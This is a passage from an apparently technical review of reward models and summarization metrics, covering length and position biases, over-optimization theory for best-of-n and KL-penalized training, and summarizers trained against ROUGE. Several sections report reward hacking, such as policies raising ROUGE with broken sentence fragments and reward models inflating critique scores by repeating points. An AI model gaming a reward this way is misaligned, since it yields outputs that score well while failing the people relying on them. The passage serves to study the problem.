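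Newer reward models can penalize length instead. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to more than twice that length. Padding should not affect how often a correct answer beats a wrong one. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance at scoring the unpadded correct answers above the wrong ones, but it usually scored the padded ones higher than the wrong ones. Several newer models penalized the padding, sometimes enough to score a wrong answer above a correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

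*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which two methods of weakening the link between reward and length also lowered overall accuracy. Both methods more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favored the longer answer. Length is partly a legitimate sign of quality, so removing all of its influence discards some information.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models systematically score text higher or lower when it resembles a particular language model's style. A difference in reward between a fine-tuned policy and a baseline chat model may therefore partly reflect the reward model's bias toward one model's style.

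A language model prompted to act as a judge has similar trouble with length. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four model judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, and winning summaries were on average 13 or 14 words longer than losing ones. When they held every summary to about a tenth of its article's length, the longer summary won only 57%. They collected no human judgments, so extra content may have justified some of the original preference.

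Swapping the order of the two summaries also changed those judges' verdicts in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout. A scalar reward model scores each summary separately, so the order can't affect its scores, and it can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A.

### Predicting human choices

Stiennon and colleagues compared reward models with other metrics by measuring how often each one agreed with a labeler on which of two summaries was better. Both summaries came from the same policy, so a metric couldn't score well just by distinguishing a better policy from a worse one.

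| Predictor | 1.3B SFT policy | 6.7B SFT policy | 6.7B policy trained on the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 68.6% | 70.8% | 60.4% |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% | 67.5% | 57.4% |
| ROUGE | 57.7% | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Log probability under the 6.7B SFT model | 61.9% | 54.3% | 47.3% |
| Longer summary | 54.4% | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| More copying from the post | 58.0% | 56.4% | 52.7% |

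ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the SFT policies, roughly as often as a rule that picks the summary with more copying. On summaries from the trained policy, its agreement fell to 50%, no better than guessing. Agreement for log probability, the quantity behind perplexity, fell below 50%. The larger reward model still agreed with labelers 62% of the time.

Part of the decline comes from the summaries being harder to choose between. Labelers' agreement with one another also dropped on the trained policy's summaries, by about 10 points with a margin of 6 points. The reward model predicted labelers' choices on these summaries about as well as another person would, while ROUGE and log probability no longer predicted them at all.

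Length helps explain why log probability performed poorly. Between two of the trained policy's summaries, log probability was higher for the longer one only 30% of the time, while labelers chose the longer one 56% of the time. The researchers may have summed the log probabilities of all the tokens, which would favor shorter summaries because every extra token lowers the total. Perplexity averages over tokens, so it wouldn't penalize length in this way.

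The reward model had an advantage over ROUGE because its training data included about 8,700 comparisons between summaries from earlier PPO-trained policies, which were similar to the summaries it was judging. Its 62% is therefore not a fair estimate for a reward model trained without such summaries. The model that was tested did transfer well to CNN/DailyMail summaries, which were not in its training data. It agreed with labelers on them 66.5% of the time, while labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time.

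### Finding the good summaries

When a score guides training or picks one summary from many, it matters most whether the highest-scoring summaries are good. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, measured this using 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with four machine summaries and the reference. Five crowd workers had rated each summary from −1 to 1. The researchers counted a summary as good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked among the top two for its article.

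They then calculated each metric's precision and recall in identifying the good summaries. They also trained a reward model on the ratings, using the same kind of pairwise loss that the OpenAI team used a year later.

| Score | Uses a reference | Precision | Recall | Rank correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Yes | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-2 | Yes | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
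| Similarity of BERT vectors | Yes | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| Learned reward | No | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

More than half of the summaries that ROUGE-1 identified as good were not good. Ties aside, at most two summaries in five can be good under this definition, so picking at random could reach a precision of 0.40. By this measure, ROUGE may be no better than chance, although it correlates with the ratings and so carries some information. The test may also underrate ROUGE because one of the five summaries was the reference, which ROUGE scores as perfect however people rated it.

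The learned reward was clearly better, though over 40% of its picks were still wrong. It needed only 2,500 rated summaries, but much of its success came from BERT, which was already trained on a large amount of text. Versions with other encoders reached a correlation of at most 0.40. The choice of loss mattered less. Training the best version to predict the ratings directly, instead of the preferred summary in each pair, gave a correlation of 0.49.

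Böhm and colleagues distinguished a good reward from a good metric. A metric should rank summaries at every level of quality and from different kinds of system, whereas a reward can be specific to one task and mainly has to separate the best summaries from the rest. So a reward that trains a policy well may be unsuitable for comparing that policy with a chat model.

### When a learned score tracks a shortcut

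A learned score can agree with human judgments because it tracks a simple feature that happens to correlate with quality. Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022), in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, call such a feature a spurious correlate. In their example, a test set contains only professional writing and ungrammatical nonsense. A grammar checker would judge quality very well there but would be useless for ranking grammatical texts.

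On the SummEval ratings of 16 systems, the learned accuracy metrics FactCC and DAE correlated more strongly with density, the average length of the passages a summary copies, than with human ratings. FactCC's correlation was 0.59 with density and 0.36 with human ratings, while DAE's was 0.76 with density and 0.38 with human ratings. Density can serve as a shortcut for judging accuracy because copied text is usually accurate, but it can't separate a true summary from a false one if both copy equally.

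Next they measured how often each metric correctly ranked two systems by accuracy, first for all pairs and then only for pairs of systems that copied little and had an average human accuracy rating above 4.5 out of 5.

| Metric | All pairs | Accurate systems that copy little |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| New metric, trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

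On all pairs, the learned metrics scored well, but no better than density. Among accurate systems that copied little, which included the best abstractive systems of the time, all three did worse than guessing. This group contained only some of the 16 systems, so the percentages come from few pairs, but the drop is about 40 points.

The new metric had an extra component for predicting density from the model's internal vectors, and training changed those vectors to make the prediction fail. FactCC with the same newer encoder ranked only 28% of the pairs in the second group correctly, so the encoder did not account for the improvement.

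A reward model can have the same problem as the factuality metrics FactCC and DAE if its training comparisons favor longer summaries. A high average agreement rate can't reveal this problem. A more informative test compares the score with simple features such as length and copying, then checks its accuracy on summaries with similar values for those features.

### Reward models as metrics

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are essentially the same kind of tool. Both take a generated text and return a score that should match human judgment, and both can learn shortcuts. Yet by Gehrmann's count, citations between the two research fields make up less than 10% of the total.

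Gehrmann used SEAHORSE, a collection of over 100,000 human judgments of summaries in several languages, to show what reward-model researchers might be missing. The task was to decide whether the article supports the summary. On 7,793 test examples, a dedicated metric trained on SEAHORSE data had a correlation of 0.59 with the human judgments. Language models given the same instructions as the human raters, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both leading models in 2025, reached only 0.42 to 0.50.

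This result supports the argument less than it first appears to. The language models were prompted judges, not scalar reward models. The dedicated metric was trained on judgments from the same collection, so it could have learned the raters' habits as well as what makes a summary accurate. GPT-5 and Gemini agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so some of the models' apparent errors may be noise in the human labels.

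A second experiment, on translation, had mixed results. CometKiwi, a small metric from 2022, chose the better of two similar English-to-Chinese translations 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It also beat GPT-4o on English-to-German translations, but lost by 12 and 18 points on translations into English.

Despite the similarities, Gehrmann opposes using one tool both to train a policy and to evaluate it, because a score is no longer an independent check on a policy that was trained on it. Gehrmann recommends that the fields share methods and tests but keep their models separate.

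### Does accuracy predict a better policy?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons it hasn't seen. Recent experiments with general chat models suggest that this accuracy is a poor predictor of the trained policy's quality. One reason, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), is that training changes what the policy writes.

*RewardBench 2* (2025) includes results for eight strong reward models built from the same kind of model as the policy. Their benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained on them with PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy.

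Two reward models with nearly equal accuracy can lead to opposite outcomes. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied generative reward models, which write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, had accuracies within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks. The researchers used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the performance of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its reward rose.

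The reward models' reasons for their choices may explain the difference. On one benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with a faulty reason, such as praising an answer's bullet points when its real strength was empathy, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Across the reward models in the study, accuracy alone had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy. Counting a choice as correct only if the reason was also right raised the correlation to between 0.92 and 0.96. The study covers only a handful of reward models, some of which the team had trained to give better reasons. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, judged the reasons. The high correlations need confirmation on models from other developers.

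In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, and used a separate reward model to stand in for true quality. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4, and was negative in some settings. They found similar trends when a GPT model judged the language models instead.

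Their explanation is that errors differ in how much they affect training. In a simplified model, the push that training gives to an output $y$ is

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability and $V$ is the policy's average reward. A wrong score for an output that the policy almost never writes has little effect. Neither does a wrong score for a poor output if it stays below the average, because training still makes that output less likely.

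Some reward-model errors help training. Suppose the best summary should get a reward of 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre one should get 0.8 and has a probability of 10%, and all others should get −1. The average reward is −0.80. Training pushes each summary's probability up or down by an amount that depends on its current probability times the difference between its reward and the average, which is 0.018 for the best summary and 0.16 for the mediocre one. The policy therefore concentrates on the mediocre summary and can stay there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre summary −1, the push on it becomes slightly negative and the best summary gains probability instead.

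Shang and colleagues therefore adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore ranking errors in which every rejected answer scored below the policy's average. The adjusted measure usually predicted the policy's improvement better than plain accuracy, but the correlation remained weak.

The quality of the reward model still matters. *CleanRM* (2026) compared ways of correcting for wrong labels in safety comparisons, then used the reward models to train policies. Qwen3-8B scored 0.665 for safety on HarmBench with ordinary training and between 0.689 and 0.749 with four existing correction methods. Correcting bad labels can remove errors that would have misled the policy, but a small difference in accuracy between two good reward models may come from errors that hardly affect training.

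## Why selecting for a score weakens it as a measure

A metric that usually ranks two ordinary summaries correctly can still give misleading results when a method searches for the highest score. A summary can score well because it is good or because the metric overrates it, and best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning favor both kinds.

### Quality plus error

For summaries of one source text, write the score as

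$$s = q + \varepsilon$$

where $q$ is quality, on the same scale as the score, and $\varepsilon$ is the error, meaning whatever is left over. Suppose quality and error are independent and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected quality of a summary with score $s$:

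$$E[q \mid s] = \bar q + \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2}\,(s-\bar s)$$

The bars mark averages. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. A summary that scores 2 points above average is then only 1 point better than average, and the other point is error. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

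The table applies the formula to best-of-n, with a standard deviation of 1 for both quality and error. All gains are relative to an average summary.

| Samples | Gain in score | Gain in quality | Gain in quality with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 2.34 |
| 256 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.83 |

As selection gets stronger, the score overstates the improvement by a growing amount, and quality improves more slowly than it would if the score had no error. But expected quality still rises linearly with the score, so independent, normally distributed error can't explain over-optimization, the stage at which the score keeps rising while quality falls.

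### What makes quality fall

Some features raise the score and harm quality, so error and quality are negatively correlated. If both are still normal and have covariance $c$, the fraction in the formula becomes

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2 + c}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2+2c}$$

This is negative only if $c$ is below $-\sigma_q^2$, which requires the error to vary more than quality does. With standard deviations of 1 for quality and 2 for error and a correlation of −0.6, quality falls by 0.08 points for each extra point of score. The relation is still a straight line, so quality either falls from the start or never falls. It can rise first and fall later only if the relation between score and quality changes at high scores.

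Selecting for a score weakens it as a measure partly because the metric's error grows as summaries become less like the data used to fit it. Suppose that adding $z$ words to a summary of typical length changes its quality by $0.1z - 0.002z^2$, because extra facts help at first and padding hurts later. A metric fitted to summaries within 10 words of the typical length could easily learn the simpler rule $0.1z$, which is off by at most 0.2 in that range. At 25 extra words, the gain in quality peaks at 1.25, while the score is 2.5. At 50 extra words, the score is 5 and the gain in quality is zero.

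Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimization pushes a policy toward unfamiliar texts, where superficial features dominate the score.

Rare but very large scoring errors can also make the selected summary worse as the number of samples grows, even if the errors are unrelated to quality. Suppose a score measures quality perfectly, except that one summary in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds 10 points. Let quality have a standard deviation of 1 point and never be more than 5 points from the average. Best-of-100 sampling selects a summary 2.3 points better than average, since the phrase rarely appears. The gain drops to 1.4 points with 1,000 samples and 0.9 with 3,000, because a summary with the phrase is selected however mediocre it is. With 10,000 samples the gain rises to 1.5, because about ten summaries contain the phrase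 and the best of them is selected.

### How strongly each method selects

Researchers usually measure optimization pressure by the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting policy, in nats (units based on natural logarithms). For best-of-n, rank all the summaries the policy could write by score and let $u$ be a summary's percentile, from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$, which gives the KL divergence that Stiennon and colleagues computed:

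$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 3.17 nats for $n = 64$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper limit, though many papers treat it as exact. If a policy can write only two outputs, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, however large $n$ is. The formula is accurate when every output is improbable. If no summary has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.01 nats at $n = 64$. The error is larger for a policy that keeps repeating a few summaries.

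Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ has a different optimum, the starting policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the summary's score. If one summary scores 1 point more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

Best-of-n uses only the ranking, while the penalized optimum uses the size of the score. The table compares how much more likely a summary becomes under each method than under the starting policy. The values assume normally distributed scores, with $\beta$ set so that both methods have a KL divergence of 3.17 nats.

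| Percentile of the score | Best-of-64 | KL-penalized optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | almost 0 | 0.04 |
| 90th | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| 99th | 34 | 15 |
| 99.9th | 60 | 101 |
| 99.99th | 64 | 491 |

Best-of-$n$ can make a summary at most $n$ times as likely, but the penalized optimum has no such cap. Suppose one summary in a million scores 30 because of a fault in the metric, and all the others score about 0. Best-of-64 has a 0.006% chance of picking it. The penalized optimum with $\beta = 1$ multiplies its weight by $e^{30}$, about ten trillion, so almost all of the output is that summary. A real training run may never reach this optimum, because it would first have to sample that summary.

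The two methods can still produce similar policies. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) notes that best-of-n approaches the penalized optimum under simplifying assumptions, but not in general. When scores are normally distributed, the average gain at a KL divergence of 3.17 nats is 2.34 standard deviations for best-of-n and 2.52 for the optimum.

### The measured curves

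Measuring the fall in quality requires reliable judgments at many levels of optimization, which would take a huge number of human labels. Gao and colleagues replaced the labelers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

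The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the average gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ (α and β in the paper) differ between methods and proxies. The first term is the initial improvement and the second is the loss that builds up. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at $a^2/4b$ when $d = a/2b$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ and declines more gradually, returning to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

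Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using results from up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Severe over-optimization is hard to reach with best-of-n because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. If quality peaks at 6 nats, which takes about 1,100 samples, the whole gain is lost at 24 nats, which would take about 70 billion. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each update starts from the policy that the previous update produced.

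Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so quality fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons generally helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy started from a higher level, so it gained less, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence can't be used to compare optimization pressure across methods. The two methods looked more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, and PPO reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

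They attribute the fall mainly to proxies failing on answers unlike their training data. Ordinary noise would only lower $a$.

The gold model also makes errors, as one riddle in the paper shows. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers from the policy, the one a small proxy scored highest was a sponge, which is correct. Among 100, it was a tornado, which had a higher proxy score than the sponge but a much lower gold score. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The curves therefore measure the gap between two reward models and miss any fall in quality that the gold model fails to detect. That fall could be large, because both models have the same design and may share weaknesses.

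Later experiments support the general shape. For example, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits policies trained without a separate reward model, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, explain why the early gain follows the square root of the KL divergence $K$. If the quality of possible answers is independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, then no method that learns from $M$ comparisons can gain more than

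$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that an answer in the data suits a new prompt. Even with $p = 1$, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the second limit by only 38%. The team tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the peak gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2$ of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit). Plain $\log M$ fit almost as well, at 0.990, so the test is only weak evidence for the square root over plain $\log M$. The formula gives an upper limit on the gain but doesn't explain why quality falls.

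### When best-of-n must rise and then fall

Khalaf and colleagues looked for conditions under which the fall is unavoidable. Let $g(u)$ be the average quality of summaries at score percentile $u$. The expected quality of best-of-n is

$$Q(n) = \int_0^1 g(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As $n$ grows, the weight moves toward $u = 1$, so $Q(n)$ approaches the quality of the highest-scoring summaries. If $g$ has a single peak below $u = 1$, $Q(n)$ must either rise and then fall, or fall from the first extra sample.

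For example, let quality be $g(u) = u - 0.5u^{20}$, where $u$ is the score percentile. Quality rises with the score up to the 89th percentile, then drops to 0.5 at the top. The expected quality is 0.48 for a single sample, 0.75 for the highest-scoring of eight and 0.60 for the highest-scoring of 64. Yet across ordinary samples, the correlation between percentile and quality is 0.97. A metric could therefore correlate strongly with quality in a standard validation and still make best-of-64 worse than best-of-8.

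The theorem assumes that quality has upper and lower limits, which holds for ratings from 1 to 7, and that no two outputs have the same score. ROUGE can produce ties because it counts words, but a program can break them at random. Khalaf and colleagues also state that $Q(n)$ has at most one turning point whatever the shape of $g$. This is too strong, because in the example with the 10-point phrase, quality rises, falls and rises again. The result holds when $g$ has one peak, but it might not have just one if the metric has several unrelated faults. Even if every source text has a single peak, the average over many texts can have more than one. The theorem also doesn't locate the peak, which may lie beyond any number of samples people would use.

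The team illustrated the effect with 60,000 generated responses to one TL;DR prompt. They made the proxy equal to the true score except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relation. This setup guaranteed that true quality would rise and then fall. They also found this pattern in some runs with small reward models trained on another model's labels. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same pattern for school mathematics problems, where the measure of quality was whether the answer was correct rather than another model's rating.

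### Heavy-tailed error

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. A normal distribution is light-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if scores under the starting policy are heavy-tailed and have a finite average, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

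The proof builds such a policy by making extreme scores more common, though still rare. Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy that raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to 0.5% gains about 7.5 points on average, with a KL divergence from the original model of only 0.07 nats. Choosing a threshold of a million and a chance of 0.0005% gives the same gain for about 0.0001 nats. Nearly all of this policy's outputs are the same as before, so if quality itself is light-tailed, its average hardly changes. A KL penalty can't prevent this, because the divergence it penalizes is so small.

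The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues thought it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow, in which case quality could still improve. They also studied selection by a threshold, which is closer to best-of-n. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of outputs above the threshold returns to the average as the threshold rises, because extremely high scores almost always come from extremely large errors.

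Selecting for a score works much better when the score's error is light-tailed and independent of quality. The penalized optimum multiplies each summary's probability by $e^{s/\beta} = e^{q/\beta}\,e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$. Because the two factors are independent, quality shifts exactly as it would with an error-free score, provided the average of $e^{\varepsilon/\beta}$ is finite. Weakening the penalty then always raises quality. Kwa and colleagues concluded that quality can rise without limit, but they assumed that it has no maximum, and a summary that is accurate and covers everything important has little room to improve.

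For summaries, the assumption that error is independent of quality is the less plausible one. Reward models have overrated longer summaries, and length also affects quality through coverage and conciseness. Kwa and colleagues gave an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality and is light-tailed, but selection still fails. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact for very good and very bad outputs, but its error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs within 1 point of average quality. Expected quality is then 0.87 at a score of 2 but only 0.29 at a score of 4, because most of the highest scores belong to mediocre outputs with large positive errors. At still higher scores, expected quality climbs slowly toward 1. The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is still right that quality does not keep growing with the score.

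Kwa and colleagues then tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores looked light-tailed, although one test of the larger model on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored extremely highly. The highest-scoring one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. A stronger search might have found worse cases.

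If reward models have light tails, heavy-tailed error probably doesn't explain the falling curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues suspect that answers with large reward errors also had features that made them worse, so error and quality were dependent. ROUGE and BERTScore F1 can't exceed 1, and the negative logarithm of perplexity can't exceed 0, so none of these scores can have a heavy upper tail. If training a summarizer on one of them lowers quality, the cause must be a link between the score's errors and the summary's faults.

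## Training against word overlap, similarity and likelihood

Before reward models became common, researchers who trained summarizers by reinforcement learning usually used ROUGE as the reward. It takes very little computation, and it was also the main score for comparing summarizers, so a system trained on it could look better even if its summaries had not improved.

### ROUGE as the only reward

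Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained three versions of a small neural network on CNN/DailyMail. The first was trained only to imitate the reference summaries. The other two started from the first and were trained further, one only to raise ROUGE-L and the other on both ROUGE-L and imitation.

For the ROUGE training, a program wrote two summaries of each article $x$. It wrote $\hat y$ by always taking the most probable next token, and $y^s$ by sampling. The loss was

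$$L_{\text{RL}} = \big(r(\hat y) - r(y^s)\big)\sum_t \log \pi(y^s_t \mid x, y^s_{<t})$$

where $r$ is the ROUGE-L score. Lowering this loss makes the sampled summary more probable if it beats the other one, and less probable if it loses. The mixed objective was $\gamma L_{\text{RL}} + (1-\gamma)L_{\text{SFT}}$, with $\gamma = 0.9984$. The weight on imitation looks tiny, but $\gamma$ also has to correct for the different sizes of the two losses.

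Crowd workers then rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, with five workers per summary.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone gave the best ROUGE scores and by far the least readable summaries. The most common fault was a string of short, broken sentences at the end. One summary, about the racing driver Jenson Button, ended with fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has" and "In 11 races", but its ROUGE-1 score was 50.0, compared with 44.0 for the mixed model's summary and 41.6 for the imitation model's. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

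Adding imitation clearly repaired the sentences, and the mixed model had slightly higher ratings than the imitation model, but the workers did not rate accuracy. All three summaries of the Button article contained errors. The mixed model's, for example, called Button a teammate of one of the other drivers, when the article was describing Lewis Hamilton and Nico Rosberg as teammates.

*Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) left the ROUGE-only model's scores out of its comparison because that model's summaries read poorly. Its own system used reinforcement learning to choose sentences from the article, and a separate model rewrote them. In a test on 100 articles, people found its summaries more relevant and more readable than those of an earlier system. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) argued that using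 ROUGE as both reward and evaluation probably amplifies its flaws, because a model can raise its ROUGE score while losing what it had learned about writing. People judged summaries more relevant when the reward included a learned combination of ROUGE-L and question-answering scores.

### ROUGE against reward models

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with reward models more directly, using best-of-n sampling. They sampled up to 2,048 summaries per post from the same 1.3-billion-parameter SFT policy and selected the one that scored highest on ROUGE or on one of three reward models. This selection produced a KL divergence from the policy of up to 6.6 nats. Labelers then judged the selected summaries.

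Selecting by ROUGE did not consistently improve the summaries. Labelers' preference for them peaked at fewer samples and at a much lower level than with any of the reward models, and fell faster after the peak. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a poor choice of scale can't explain ROUGE's result.

ROUGE even had an advantage over the reward models, because it used each post's reference summary, which they did not receive. But the reference also limits ROUGE, because labelers liked the TL;DR references less than summaries from the policies trained on a reward model. People also preferred those policies' summaries to the ones from the SFT policies, which had slightly higher ROUGE scores. Stiennon and colleagues noted that Böhm and colleagues had found a similar preference in 2019, when people chose summaries from a policy trained on a learned reward over those from one trained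 on ROUGE.

### What each formula rewards

The broken endings make more sense after working out when an extra word raises each score. Suppose a summary has $n$ words, its reference has $k$, and $m$ words match. ROUGE-1 recall is then $m/k$, precision is $m/n$ and F1 is $2m/(n+k)$. If one more word has a probability $p$ of adding a match, the expected F1 rises when

$$\frac{2(m+p)}{n+k+1} > \frac{2m}{n+k}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{m}{n+k} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

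The same steps give a condition for the other scores.

| Reward | One more word raises the expected reward if |
|---|---|
| Recall | it has any chance of adding a match |
| Precision | its chance of adding a match is above the current precision |
| F1 | its chance of adding a match is above half the current F1 |
| Average log probability | its probability under the scoring model is above 1/perplexity |
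| Total log probability | never |

Recall rewards longer summaries, because an extra word never lowers the score. Precision rewards short summaries made of safe words, since adding a word less likely to match the reference than the current average lowers the expected score.

F1 balances precision and recall, but a word can be worth adding even if it is unlikely to match. With an F1 of 0.40, it needs only a 20% chance. Common words such as "in" and "the" can often meet that threshold, whether or not they form a sentence, which probably explains the fragments that Paulus and colleagues saw. The threshold is only approximate for ROUGE-L, where a new match must also fit the reference's word order.

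BERTScore F1 can also rise when a summary adds irrelevant tokens along with a missing word. For example, a summary and its reference might each have 40 tokens, with precision and recall both at 0.90. Adding the missing word raises that word's match from 0.84 to 0.98. If two irrelevant tokens are added with it, each matching at 0.80, F1 still rises slightly, but with three it falls.

A likelihood reward favors predictable text. If a summary has a perplexity of 10, adding any token with a probability above 0.1 raises the average log probability, and repeated phrases soon become that predictable. If the reward is the total log probability instead, it favors the shortest summary the policy can produce. Paulus and colleagues avoided both problems by using the likelihood of the reference summaries to keep the writing readable.

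These incentives don't guarantee that a policy will learn to exploit the faults, since training can only reinforce texts that the policy happens to sample. But researchers have shown that the faults exist by building texts that score well on standard metrics and are not summaries at all.

### Critiques that multiply and repeat

Recall and F1 can cause the same problems when a language model counts matching ideas instead of matching words. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) trained generative reward models to critique two answers before choosing the better one. To discourage right choices made for bad reasons, it also rewarded critiques that resembled those of human annotators. Another language model listed the points in the reward model's critique and the human one, then measured their overlap.

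The team first tested several versions of this score on 49 critiques they had labeled sound or unsound. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the scorer, recall over all points classified 94% of them correctly, the best result in the test. F1 over only the main points classified 92% correctly, one critique fewer.

Recall failed as a training reward. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its benchmark results got worse as its reward rose. Recall's accuracy on the 49 critiques did not reveal this problem, because the model that wrote them had not yet been trained to raise recall.

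The researchers chose F1 instead, and it worked in runs of about 150 steps. Two models did better when trained both to choose the right answer and to match the human critiques than when trained only to choose the right answer. But in much longer runs, the model began to repeat the same critique. Its answers became far too long, its score for critiques rose implausibly, and its choices became less accurate. The same happened with a learned model that predicted the critique score.

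Repetition can raise F1 if the scorer counts every copy as a match. Suppose a person made two points and the model made four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the model states its matching point three more times, precision becomes 4/7 and F1 rises to 0.53 with no new content. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the scorer to check for repeated arguments first. They gave no figures for how often either fault occurred.

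### Rewarding a confident prediction

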